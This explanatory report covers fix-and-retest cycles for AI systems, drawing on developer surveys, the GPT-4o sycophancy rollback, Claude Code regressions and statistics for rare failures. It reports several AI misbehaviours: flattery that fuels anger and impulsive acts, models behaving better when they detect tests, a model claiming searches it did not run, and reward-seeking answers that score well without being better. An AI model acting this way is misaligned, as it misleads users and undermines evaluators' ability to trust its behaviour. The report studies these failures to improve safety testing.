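# Iterative refinement as a safeguard against AI failures: how fix-and-retest cycles work and whether they stop failures from recurring

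## What is iterative refinement, and how widely do developers use it?

Iterative refinement means finding something an AI product gets wrong, changing the product, testing it again, and repeating this until the results are satisfactory to its developers. For example, in *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Lin and colleagues (2025) interviewed a developer who was building a speech recogniser for children in several rural areas. Rural accents were a concern because recognisers tend to do badly with accents that seldom appear in their training recordings. The developer's team gathered recordings of more varied speech from local organisations and trained the recogniser further on them. The next step is to test it again. If it still gets too many of the children's words wrong, the team collects more recordings or tries something else.

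Developers of chatbots, AI agents and driverless cars fix and retest their systems in much the same way. It is fairly easy to find out how often they do this, but harder to find out whether it stops failures from recurring.

### The basic terms

The trained network that turns the children's speech into words is a *model*. The children use a *system*, which consists of the model and its prompts (written instructions that the model receives), filters, tools, other software and human operators. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates the difference with two OpenAI products. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, content processing and web access. A developer can repair a failure by retraining the model, or by changing only the rest of the system, such as by rewording a prompt or adding a filter. The second approach is usually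 cheaper and quicker, but it leaves the model's underlying tendency unchanged.

An *AI failure* is an instance in which an AI component behaves in an unintended, incorrect or unsafe way and causes direct harm or could do so. Gao and colleagues use nearly the same definition and exclude indirect harms, such as carbon emissions, and speculative ones, such as superintelligence. A *failure mode* is a class of failures that share a recognisable pattern. One misheard sentence can be a failure, while the tendency to mishear rural children is a failure mode. Much of the difficulty with iterative refinement is that developers can often fix one particular failure, if only by training on the exact sentence that went wrong, but users need the whole class to go away, including failures on sentences that nobody has spoken yet. *Recurrence* is the reappearance of a failure mode after a fix has been released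 to the public.

Developers first pre-train a large model on billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months and, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. They then shape how the model behaves through further training, called *post-training*. This includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a chosen set of examples such as the accent recordings, and reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards the outputs it wants and penalises the others. Repeating pre-training to fix a single fault would be far too expensive, so developers mostly repair large models in post-training. Along the way they save versions of the model, called *checkpoints*. A checkpoint under consideration for release is a *release candidate*. Developers can use checkpoints to compare the model before and after a fix, and to go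 back if the fix made things worse.

Developers learn of some failures through complaints or usage logs. They find others through *red teaming*, in which people or other models try to make a system fail so that the developer can fix the problems they find. A *fix-and-retest cycle* is any round of finding a failure, changing the model or system, testing again and deciding whether to release. It is a *break-fix cycle* if testers deliberately provoke the failures that the next round of training addresses.

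A retest has to cover more than the original failure. Suppose the retrained recogniser now copes with rural children but has become worse with city children. This is a *regression*, a behaviour that was right before an update and is wrong after it. To catch regressions, developers keep a set of tests, called a *regression suite*, that every new version must pass. These tests are often built from past failures.

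Tests can also be too easy. If the team tests the recogniser on the recordings it used for training, a high score may show only that the model has memorised them. Benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models, have the same problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists it as data contamination, in which developers train a model on questions that are later used to test it, making the score too high. A *held-out test* avoids this by using cases the team did not use to make or choose the fix. For the speech recogniser, that would mean testing on children whose voices the team had never used, preferably from villages it had never visited.

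### Two practices with similar names

Researchers also use "iterative refinement" to describe a language model drafting, checking and rewriting an answer within a single conversation. Reasoning systems, which generate intermediate steps before a final answer, do something similar. In an example from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, such a system works on a riddle by considering a pencil, coffee beans and a candle before settling on the coffee bean. Unlike refinement by developers, this process doesn't produce a new version of the model, so a mistake the system corrects in one conversation can recur in the next.

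Some AI companies use the phrase "iterative deployment" for releasing products gradually so that society has time to adapt. This overlaps with iterative refinement, since every release exposes a product to people who will find new ways for it to fail. But a company could release its products gradually without fixing any of the failures they find.

### How often developers do it

The practice appears to be routine among companies that train the largest models. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers typically alternate between post-training and testing until the model meets their specifications, then keep improving it after release as problems emerge in real use. The report also notes that outsiders know little about how these companies develop, safeguard and test their most advanced models.

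The evidence is better for *downstream developers*, who build software on top of models that somebody else has trained. Gao and colleagues studied these developers in three ways.

The researchers began with interviews of about an hour each. They contacted 667 users of Hugging Face, a website where people share models and datasets. Thirteen took part, and the researchers added five developers from their own professional networks. Two interviews yielded nothing useful, leaving 16. The researchers drew up lists of concerns, practices and difficulties from the transcripts, then surveyed a larger group about them through Prolific, a website that supplies survey participants. They recruited 130 people and kept 86, after removing those who lacked relevant experience, described their projects unconvincingly or failed an attention check. Lastly, they downloaded all 874 incidents then in the AI Incident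 Database, a public collection of harms and near-harms from AI systems, and labelled each by the kind of failure.

Iterative refinement is one of four technical safeguards described in the study, alongside filters, security practices and better data. Developers adjust the model, evaluate it for possible failures, and repeat until the results are satisfactory. Eleven of the 16 interviewees mentioned it, though what they did varied considerably. One first checked whether the team had made a mistake in the fine-tuning. Other remedies were to switch to a different model or checkpoint, or to retrain on better data, as in the accent case. Rewriting prompts is an easier fix available for language models, and the developer who had checked the fine-tuning also described doing this to keep a model polite.

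What counts as "satisfactory" in that description depends on the test, and teams that all refine and retest can use very different tests. One interviewee complained that "there is no metric to decide if the model is safe enough". That developer's team picked some questions at random and checked whether the answers were safe. Another interviewee scored outputs automatically and passed the worst ones to human reviewers.

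The survey put numbers on all this. Respondents rated how often they used each practice on a scale from 1 to 4, where 1 meant never, 2 only when necessary, 3 regularly, and 4 as a critical priority. They rated each practice separately for three kinds of risk: problems with data, problems with the model's behaviour (unreliable, biased or harmful outputs, or leaks of private information), and misuse by the people who use the software. The average scores in Gao and colleagues were:

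| Practice | Data | Model behaviour | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refining models and systems iteratively | 3.00 | 3.24 | 2.98 |
| Testing and evaluating the model | 2.95 | 3.22 | 2.94 |
| Ensuring dataset quality | 3.26 | 3.21 | 3.29 |
| Following security practices | 3.26 | 3.21 | 3.26 |
| Working with other teams and experts | 3.08 | 3.12 | 3.07 |
| Building test datasets | 3.00 | 3.05 | 2.99 |
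| Keeping documentation | 2.79 | 3.04 | 2.95 |
| Collecting user feedback | 2.88 | 2.86 | 2.85 |

For risks from how a model behaves, developers use refinement somewhat more than "regularly". Refinement has the highest score in that column, but its lead of 0.02 over testing is too small to mean anything. Only 13% of respondents gave it low priority for this kind of risk.

For misuse, the score drops to 2.98. Gao and colleagues compared each respondent's two ratings and got a p-value of 0.004, which means that if developers refined equally often for both kinds of risk, a gap at least this large would turn up by chance about four times in a thousand. The effect size was 0.33, or roughly a third of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely ratings spread. Gao and colleagues call that a medium effect, but it is a bit closer to small by the common rule of thumb, where 0.2 is small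 and 0.5 is medium. Developers use refinement somewhat more often when the model itself misbehaves, but they still use it fairly regularly against misuse.

This tendency makes sense because a team can retrain a speech recogniser that mishears children, but retraining does much less to stop customers from using software for something it was never fit for. One interviewee, for example, had seen people use an uncertified program for medical purposes.

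### Where the failures to be fixed come from

Collecting user feedback had the lowest average score of the eight practices in the table, at 2.86, and 12.8% of respondents never did it. Some open-source developers told Gao and colleagues that they release their software "as is" and rarely go back to what users report. This matters because a fix-and-retest cycle can only start from a failure that somebody has noticed. Developers who seldom hear from users will mostly fix what they had already thought of testing, and one interviewee admitted to dealing with "basically the problems that I see".

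Gailmard, Spence and colleagues argue that testing the most advanced general-purpose models before release often can't catch most problems, because many risks depend heavily on context and may become apparent only after release. They propose reporting systems, like those in healthcare and transport, to collect accounts of harmful events from developers and users.

Fourteen of the 16 interviewees tested their models for failures, but only five mentioned reading about a model's known risks beforehand, and only three mentioned examining the data behind it. Much refinement therefore starts without the developer having looked up the model's published weaknesses.

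In a survey by Gao and colleagues, 85% of respondents agreed that the available evaluation methods and benchmarks have gaps, and 85% said the same about tools for monitoring software after release. Some 83% had trouble tracking how a model's behaviour drifts over time and keeping it up to date. Part of that trouble is that developers often cannot reproduce a failure that a user has seen, so they cannot properly retest it. Fewer respondents, 64%, agreed that measures against failures reduce accuracy or efficiency, and 14% disagreed.

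A smaller study helps explain why developers so often change the data. For *Industry Practitioners' Perspectives on AI Model Quality*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 practitioners and surveyed another 50. A major obstacle was data imbalance, where a training set has many examples of common cases and few of rare ones. The rural accents are an example of this. Practitioners dealt with it partly through active learning, which means choosing the new examples that would teach the model most and collecting or labelling those first. Practitioners broadly agreed with the statements drawn from the interviews, but their agreement that a remedy is effective is still an opinion.

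### Frequency and effectiveness

Of the 874 incidents, 440 (50.3%) involved a model that was unreliable or not robust, such as driving software that ran red lights or misidentified objects. Harmful, biased or inappropriate outputs occurred in 32.4%, careless or unintended use in 30.9%, and malicious use in 27.7%. One incident could carry several labels, and 15.1% combined an unreliable model with careless or unintended use. The two largest categories are failures of model behaviour, the kind for which developers most often report using iterative refinement. Gao and colleagues noticed this and write that frequent failures in the database "raise questions about [the] effectiveness" of testing and iterative refinement.

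These questions can't be answered with the incident figures, because the survey respondents did not necessarily build any of the systems in the database, and the two groups of systems differ. About 20% of the incidents concerned safety-critical systems, whose failure could kill someone or seriously damage property or the environment. Only 9.3% of the systems that survey respondents described were safety-critical.

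A deeper problem is that the database contains only failures. It doesn't record the accidents that fixes prevented or how often the same products worked properly. The 50.3% is a share of reported incidents, so it doesn't measure how often AI systems fail. If refinement had prevented nine out of ten failures in every category, the percentages would be the same.

The survey relies on developers' own reports of how often they do something, not on observation. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that their findings may not carry over to safety-critical systems, where rules are usually stricter. Even direct observation of how often developers repeat the cycle would not show how well their fixes work. A developer who goes through the cycle ten times because the first nine fixes failed would score higher on frequency than one whose first fix worked.

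Even for the accent case, the clearest example in the study, Gao and colleagues report what the team did and why but give no error rate from before or after the retraining. To tell whether it worked, readers would need the share of words the recogniser got wrong for rural children before and after, measured on held-out recordings, and a check that other children were no worse off. They would also need the same measurement some months after release. Roughly similar figures exist for some language models, AI agents and driverless cars, and most come from the companies that made the fixes.

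## What happens in one cycle, from a reported failure to a new release?

After someone notices a failure, the developer tries to reproduce it, classifies it by failure mode, looks for the cause and chooses a fix. The new version must then pass the regression suite and be approved for release. Careful developers release it to a few users first, monitor its behavior, and keep the old version in case they need to restore it. Small teams skip several of these stages, and even the largest AI companies get some of them wrong.

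### Finding the failure

Users report some failures by pressing a thumbs-down button or writing to support. According to *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, these reports provide real examples of problems nobody anticipated. But few users send them, and those who do mostly report severe problems and rarely explain what went wrong.

Usage logs cover far more conversations, but someone has to search them. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) had reasoning models look for ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood got worse, then judge whether ChatGPT had done something wrong to cause it. Such conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain a breach of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. In one, a user asked for an Excel macro to delete some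 data but didn't make clear whether to delete whole rows. ChatGPT wrote code that deleted the rows, and the user reported losing everything.

A search that starts from unhappy users tends to miss failures that users enjoy, such as flattery. Red teams, such as the ones in Microsoft's break-fix cycle, can look for such failures directly and before release.

A useful failure report includes the whole conversation, the model version and the settings, but many reports contain only a complaint.

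### Reproducing it

The developer then tries to reproduce the failure, which is harder with AI than with ordinary software. The same prompt can give a different answer each time, and the answer also depends on the software around the model.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes how, in early March 2026, the company began investigating complaints that Claude Code, a tool in which Claude writes and edits software, had got worse. At first Anthropic could not distinguish these complaints from the normal variation in user feedback, and neither its tests nor its own staff's use reproduced the problem. Anthropic had made three harmful changes on different dates, affecting different groups of users, and together they looked like one vague decline.

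The hardest bug to find was in a change meant to make resuming an old session cheaper. When a user came back after more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to discard Claude's earlier reasoning once. Instead it did so again on every later turn, so Claude had less and less record of why it had made its choices. The bug got past human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. Two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce, and finding the cause took over a week. Anthropic now wants more of its staff to use the exact version that customers have.

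A reproduced failure can become a test case. Anthropic recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple cases from real failures, each clear enough that two experts would independently agree on whether an answer passes. It also recommends writing a correct answer for each, to prove that the task is possible and that the grading works.

Sometimes the test itself needs fixing. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark about reproducing published research. An Anthropic researcher found several faults in the test, including a grader that rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". The score rose to 95% after the faults were repaired and the software around the model restricted it less. A team that trusted the first score might have spent weeks retraining a model that could already do most of the tasks.

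### Grouping failures and finding the cause

Next, the developer has to work out which failures share a failure mode. Sheahan had the AI judges sort their findings into clusters. The clusters for GPT-5 contained more complaints about tone than those for GPT-4o, which matched users' social media posts about GPT-5 being less warm.

Teams can define these groups so narrowly that they fix only one misheard sentence, or so broadly that they miss a cause. For example, if the team behind the speech recogniser for rural children files every error from the villages under "rural accents", it may overlook the bad microphones in some schools, which more accent recordings won't fix.

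In *Faulty or Ready?*, Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2023) studied how practitioners looked for the causes of failures before large language models were in wide use. They interviewed 18 people who built machine learning software at companies and public organisations. They showed each a made-up case in which an intern had trained an image classifier to tell blind people which room they were in, and asked whether the classifier was ready to deploy. The intern had taken the training images from the web, where rooms tend to look like catalogue pictures, while users would be taking their own photos at home.

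The textbook method is to guess the cause, test the guess, and only then make a fix. Only three of the 18 participants tested their guesses before trying a fix. One of them, who suspected that the classifier recognised kitchens by their white surfaces, would have covered up everything that wasn't white to see whether the classifier became more confident. Most of the others would make a change, retrain the model and see whether the score went up. Less experienced participants usually blamed the data, while the most experienced tended to try different model designs and training settings first.

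Trial and error can produce a good fix, but it is weak evidence of what caused the failure. Retraining on more kitchen pictures might raise the score because the new pictures happen to resemble the test pictures. Balayn and colleagues also think that testing a guess directly probably takes fewer resources than retraining the model for each guess.

Anthropic was more systematic with another of its three Claude Code problems, removing lines from the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) and measuring the effect of each. One line told Claude to write no more than 25 words between actions and, in most cases, no more than 100 words in its final answer. This line lowered performance on one test by 3% for both models that Anthropic checked. Anthropic had missed the drop during several weeks of earlier testing because it had not run this test.

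### Where developers can make the fix

A developer can often fix the same failure in several ways. Suppose a customer service agent promises refunds that the company doesn't give. The developer could add a line to the prompt, replace an outdated policy document that the agent reads, or take away its permission to issue refunds. A filter could catch the promise before the customer sees it. The developer could also retrain the model, switch to another one, or stop using the agent for refunds.

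These options compare roughly as follows. The times assume that the team already has the necessary tools and data.

| Place of the fix | Speed | Reach | Common side effects | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Minutes to days | Every conversation with that prompt, but a weaker effect than training | Worse answers on unrelated tasks | Restore the old wording |
| Retrieved data and tool permissions | Hours to days | Failures that depend on that document or tool | Missing information, or tasks the agent can no longer do | Restore the document or permission |
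| Input and output filters | Days to weeks | Whatever the filter recognises, whichever model is behind it | Harmless requests blocked, slower answers | Switch the filter off |
| Fine-tuning data | Days to weeks | Often similar cases that were not in the data | Loss of other skills, unexpected changes elsewhere | Return to an earlier checkpoint |
| Preference training | Weeks | Broad habits such as tone and honesty | Answers that score well without being better | Return to an earlier checkpoint |
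| A different model | Days to months | Everything the model does | New failures, and prompts that need rewriting | Switch back, if the old model is still available |
| Narrower permitted use | Hours to days | The whole situation, if users comply | Users lose something they wanted | Lift the restriction |

Prompts are quick to change, but as OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) notes, they affect a model's outputs less than post-training does. Filters and permissions don't depend on the model behaving well, so they are useful when a failure could do serious damage. For example, an agent whose permission to delete files has been removed can't delete them even if it still tries to.

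Developers can also combine fixes. In *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) call this defence-in-depth, in which training reduces how often the model misbehaves, filters catch some of the remaining failures, and monitoring after release catches some of what the filters miss. Developers often change the prompt or add a filter immediately, then repair the model in the next round of training.

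### What fine-tuning changes

Fine-tuning on corrected examples changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Suppose a rural child says "barn", and the recogniser gives "born" a probability of 70% and "barn" only 10%. The training example pairs the recording with the right word, and the training program calculates a *loss*, which measures how wrong the model was. A standard loss is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave the right word. Here p = 0.1, so the loss is about 2.3.

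The program then works out whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the loss, and moves every weight a small step that way. After many steps over many recordings, the model might give "barn" a probability of 80%, for a loss of 0.22. If the recordings are varied enough, the model will also do better on words and children not included in them.

The difficulty is that the same weights also handle city children. If the training set contains only rural recordings, the loss doesn't go up when the model gets worse at understanding anybody else. Researchers call the resulting loss of old skills *catastrophic forgetting*. The usual remedy is to mix the new examples with old and general ones, so that the program minimises a combined loss:

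L = (1 − λ) × L(new examples) + λ × L(old and general examples)

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the old material counts. If λ is too low, the model loses earlier abilities, and if it is too high, the original failure remains almost as common as before. The old material should include the corrected examples from earlier cycles, or this fix may undo the previous ones.

When new examples are scarce, developers sometimes make more. The practitioners Wang and colleagues interviewed still used traditional methods for this, such as altering copies of existing examples or repeating the rare ones.

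A small amount of fine-tuning can have wide effects. Bengio and colleagues cite models that gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects after researchers fine-tuned them to write insecure code.

Something like tone has no single right answer to train on, so developers use preference training. People or other models rate several answers, and reinforcement learning makes the higher-rated kind more likely. The model learns to produce whatever gets high ratings, which isn't always what the developer wanted. Bengio and colleagues note that human ratings can be inconsistent, incomplete or wrong in the same direction every time.

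### Testing the new version

The retrained model, now a release candidate, has to pass both the test that the old version failed and the regression suite. Anthropic separates tests of things an agent can't yet do well, where scores should start low, from regression tests, nearly all of which the agent should pass. Once the agent has mastered a task, the tests for that task move into the regression suite.

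OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a recent example of such testing. OpenAI reran attacks that had worked in earlier rounds and wrote tests around real conversations that its existing models had handled poorly. These tests are deliberately hard, so the failure rates on them are much higher than in ordinary use.

A test suite can mislead developers if it checks only one side of a behaviour. When Anthropic was teaching Claude to search the web, it could have ended up with a model that searched for almost everything if it had tested only whether Claude searched when it should. The team therefore added questions that Claude should answer from memory, such as who founded Apple. Balancing the two took many rounds of changes to both the prompts and the tests.

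Developers also make plain mistakes in testing. OpenAI corrected GPT-6 Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, nearly three weeks after publishing them, because it had set up the original run wrongly.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a way to estimate how often a failure will happen in ordinary use, which hard test cases don't show. OpenAI takes recent conversations from users who allow this use of their data, removes the old model's answer from each, has the release candidate write a new one, and counts the failures.

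To check the method, OpenAI registered predictions for 20 kinds of bad behaviour before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking, and made similar predictions in retrospect for other GPT-5 models. The median estimate was off by a factor of 1.5, so if a failure happened 10 times in 100,000 messages, a typical estimate would be about 7 or 15. The worst estimates were off by a factor of roughly 15. OpenAI says the method can't measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages, so rare but disastrous failures still need red teaming.

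This approach also makes tests harder for models to recognise. Models can often tell when somebody is testing them, and may behave better as a result. GPT-5.2 recognised traditional tests almost every time, but it labelled only 5.1% of the simulated conversations as tests, close to the 5.4% for real ones.

### Deciding to release it

Someone then has to decide whether the results are good enough. In the study by Balayn and colleagues, one participant wanted more than 95% accuracy because the users were blind. Another asked, "What would the business be happy with?" A third would accept mistakes a person would also make. None of them had a precise way to weigh one kind of failure against another.

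Large AI companies have *blocking* tests, which a model must pass before release, but they still use a lot of judgement. GPT-5's main chat model did significantly worse than GPT-4o on tests for threatening hate speech and sexual exploitation. OpenAI released it anyway. The company noted that another of its models had a similar score on the hate speech test, and that its researchers judged the sexual exploitation failures to be of low severity. It promised further improvements.

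### Rolling it out, and rolling it back

In a *staged rollout*, a new version goes to a few users first and reaches everybody only if nothing goes wrong. Developers often use this stage for an *A/B test*, in which some users get the new version and others keep the old one. The test shows what real users do, but a clear result can take days or weeks, and it measures only what the developer thought to count.

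After the Claude Code problems, Anthropic said it would use gradual rollouts and waiting periods for any change that might make Claude less capable. OpenAI at first restricted GPT-6 Astra even among its own staff. Inside the company, monitoring software tracks what the model does with its tools and alerts people who can stop it.

If monitoring finds a serious problem, the developer can roll back to the previous version. This is fairly easy for a chatbot that runs on the company's own servers, whereas a carmaker may have to issue a recall. Rolling back also removes any improvements that came with the update, and it can't restore files an agent has already deleted.

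### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The update had made the model *sycophantic*, meaning that it told users what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), as well as flattering users, the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

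The update combined several changes, including to memory and to how the model learned from user feedback. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it individually. One rewarded the model in training for the kinds of answers that got a thumbs-up from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that thumbs-up data made the sycophancy worse because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. An earlier, shorter account, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, similarly attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. This explanation is plausible, but it remains the company's best guess because neither account reports an experiment that removed the changes one at a time.

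Before release, the update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, including tests of behaviour, and the few users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. But some of OpenAI's expert testers, who talk to each new model, said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were mostly worried about its tone and style, and didn't name sycophancy as the problem.

OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, though its staff had been discussing the risk for some time. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, pointed out to Fortune (2025) that the Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for how its models should behave, already had a section on avoiding sycophancy.

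OpenAI gave good test results more weight than a few testers' vague unease, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The results were also weaker evidence than they seemed, because OpenAI's A/B tests count thumbs-up ratings, among other things, and the update had trained the model partly on such ratings. A model that had learned to please users in the moment would be likely to do well in both the training and the tests.

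The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and reached everybody on Friday. By Sunday, user feedback and internal monitoring had made the problem clear. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced the flattery. On Monday it started restoring the previous version of GPT-4o. The rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to avoid causing new problems.

OpenAI then changed its release rules so that problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality, can block a release even if they are hard to measure and the A/B tests look good. The company said it would give more weight to its expert testers, add sycophancy tests to the release process, and sometimes let volunteers try a new version early. It also promised to announce small updates and explain their known limitations. It had not announced this one because it expected the effects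 to be subtle.

### Did the flattery go away?

The rollback only returned GPT-4o to its earlier behaviour. OpenAI's more lasting fix came with GPT-5 in August 2025. During post-training, OpenAI scored the model's answers for sycophancy and rewarded the model for avoiding it. On a fixed set of realistic conversations, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 for sycophancy, GPT-5's main chat model 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040 (lower is better). In early tests with real users, OpenAI found that GPT-5's chat model gave sycophantic answers less often than GPT-4o did, by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users.

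These are large improvements over the GPT-4o that remained after the rollback, not over the unusually sycophantic version. But OpenAI had trained GPT-5 to do well on a sycophancy score of its own, so a good score afterwards is partly expected. The results from real users are better evidence, though OpenAI scored those too.

Some outside evidence comes from a study by Kirgis and colleagues, cited in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026). A language model played the user in 20-turn conversations across 14 scenarios. The average intensity of ChatGPT's flattery fell by about half, from 1.66 with GPT-4o to 0.78 with GPT-5.

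That study looked mainly at open praise. Klem and Peters tested less obvious forms, such as softening deserved criticism or taking the user's side in a quarrel, whichever side that is. They gave the same prompts to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek through the consumer apps and through the interfaces that software developers use. The apps were generally more sycophantic, although on quarrels DeepSeek's app was much less sycophantic than its developer interface. Researchers mostly test models through the developer interfaces, so their results may understate how sycophantic the products that most people use are.

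Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) found in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* that a chatbot built on OpenAI models still gave 63% more arguments for what the user was already inclined to do than against it. They also compared 102 other models from 17 companies and found no trend towards more sycophancy over time.

They also had 1,500 people make decisions with and without a chatbot's advice. The advice brought people with opposite leanings closer together, which most of the experts they surveyed had not expected. When the researchers made the chatbot more sycophantic, people found it less useful and less enjoyable. This seems to conflict with some users liking the April update, but those users were judging several changes at once, and some of the changes besides the added sycophancy may have been real improvements.

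OpenAI's sycophancy fix also left related problems for later cycles. In October 2025, the company updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in emotional distress, with help from more than 170 mental health experts. *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the update cut inadequate responses by 65–80%.

### Two official versions of the cycle

OpenAI could decide for itself what counted as good enough, and it did so after seeing the results. Medical device manufacturers have less freedom. In the United States, they normally need new permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a significant change to a device's software, which would make frequent retraining slow and expensive.

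A law passed in 2022 lets manufacturers submit a *predetermined change control plan* along with the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without applying again. Under guidance that the FDA finalised in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025, the plan should describe the changes, explain how the manufacturer will make and test them, and assess their benefits and risks.

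For example, the maker of software that finds tumours in scans might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners. In the plan, the maker would specify which data it will use, how it will test the new version, and how many tumours that version must find. If the new version falls short, the maker can't release it under the plan. A significant change that isn't in the plan generally needs a new application.

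Setting the pass mark in advance stops a company from lowering it when the results disappoint. It might not have prevented OpenAI's mistake, because a plan can only include tests that somebody has thought of, and OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy.

Article 9 of the European Union's AI Act deals with this partly by requiring companies to keep looking for new risks. It applies to providers of *high-risk* AI systems, such as software for hiring or credit scoring, and describes risk management as a "continuous iterative process" that lasts the system's whole life. Providers must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse. They must take measures against these risks, test the system against metrics and thresholds set beforehand, and use what they learn after release to look for further risks. The remaining risk must be acceptable,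 but the Article doesn't define "acceptable" with a number.

The Act also has a provision similar to the FDA's plans. If a high-risk system keeps learning after its release, changes that the provider specified in the original assessment don't count as a substantial modification, so they don't require a new assessment.

Under the Act's original timetable, Article 9 would have applied to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and until August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

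## How can a retest show that a fix worked?

Setting a pass mark in advance, as the FDA's plans require, is useful only if the test measures the right thing. After fixing the customer service agent that promised refunds the company doesn't give, the developer might claim that the agent now handles the original conversations correctly, that it handles similar conversations correctly, or that customers get fewer false promises than before. Each claim needs different test data, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

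### Three claims and the data they need

The developer can rerun the original conversations, which takes little effort and exposes fixes that do nothing at all. But the developer has usually made the fix with these conversations in mind, so it may not work on others. If the customers had asked about refunds for late parcels, a new line in the prompt about late parcels might fix those conversations without helping customers whose parcels were damaged.

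To show that the agent handles similar conversations, the developer needs a held-out test that covers damaged parcels, cancelled orders and other common reasons for wanting a refund. The test should contain many cases, because models can pass one question and fail another that looks much the same to people. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 136 families of four simple prompts. All the prompts in a family need the same skill, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam. When one of the 12 best models failed in a family, it usually failed on just one of the four prompts. In one family, 15 of the 18 models got the same prompt wrong, and that prompt accounted for 78 of the family's 89 failed runs. A developer who had tested only the other three prompts would have missed most of the failures. Even a held-out test can be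 too easy if its cases closely resemble the training data.

To show that the failure has become rarer in use, the developer needs to test the new version on ordinary conversations, with each kind about as common as it is among customers. Testing only on difficult cases isn't enough, because the new version can improve on those while getting worse at something far more common.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, compared the two kinds of data for several of OpenAI's GPT-5 models. They checked whether tests had predicted the direction of change for failures whose rate in ChatGPT rose or fell by at least a factor of 1.5 from one model to the next. For types of disallowed content, tests on real prompts that had made earlier models fail were right 54% of the time, little better than chance. Tests that replayed ordinary conversations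 with the new model, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.4, were right 92% of the time.

Replaying conversations can still badly underestimate how often a failure will occur. GPT-5.4 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues predicted that this would happen 1.7 times per 100,000 answers, but they measured 35.2 after release. They think most of the error came from differences between the simulation and the real ChatGPT.

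Measuring the rate after release avoids that problem, but a developer who compares the rates before and after a fix could easily credit it with an unrelated change. Failure rates typically varied more while a single GPT-5 model was in use than they did between one model and the next. OpenAI was changing system prompts during these periods, and users may have been asking different things. Comparing the old and new versions in an A/B test is safer.

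### How many clean trials are enough?

Suppose the agent makes a false promise in 40 of 1,000 realistic test conversations, or 4%. After the fix, it makes none in 300. If the fix had done nothing, the chance of 300 conversations without a false promise would be 0.96³⁰⁰, or about one in 200,000. The fix almost certainly helped, but the agent may still sometimes make false promises.

If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. At any higher rate, n trials would produce at least one failure more than 95% of the time. For small p, the bound is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this approximation the *rule of three*.

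With 300 clean trials, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/300, or 1%. If a million customers a day have a conversation in which the failure could occur, the agent might still make up to 10,000 false promises a day.

| Clean trials, with no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Possible failures a day in a million relevant uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
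| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 |

The true failure rate could be much lower than the bound, or even zero, but the test can't show that. If one trial fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, so showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 would take about 47,000 trials instead of 30,000.

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. If the developer runs 30 conversations ten times each, the 300 trials cover only 30 situations, and the agent may still fail in others.

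Most tests are too small to rule out rare failures. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that a typical test set has hundreds to thousands of queries, while widely used models answer billions a day. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), an evaluation with a million samples put one small model's failure rate at 0.025% and another's at 0.061% on one type of school maths problem. On a 300-question test, both models would probably have got a perfect score.

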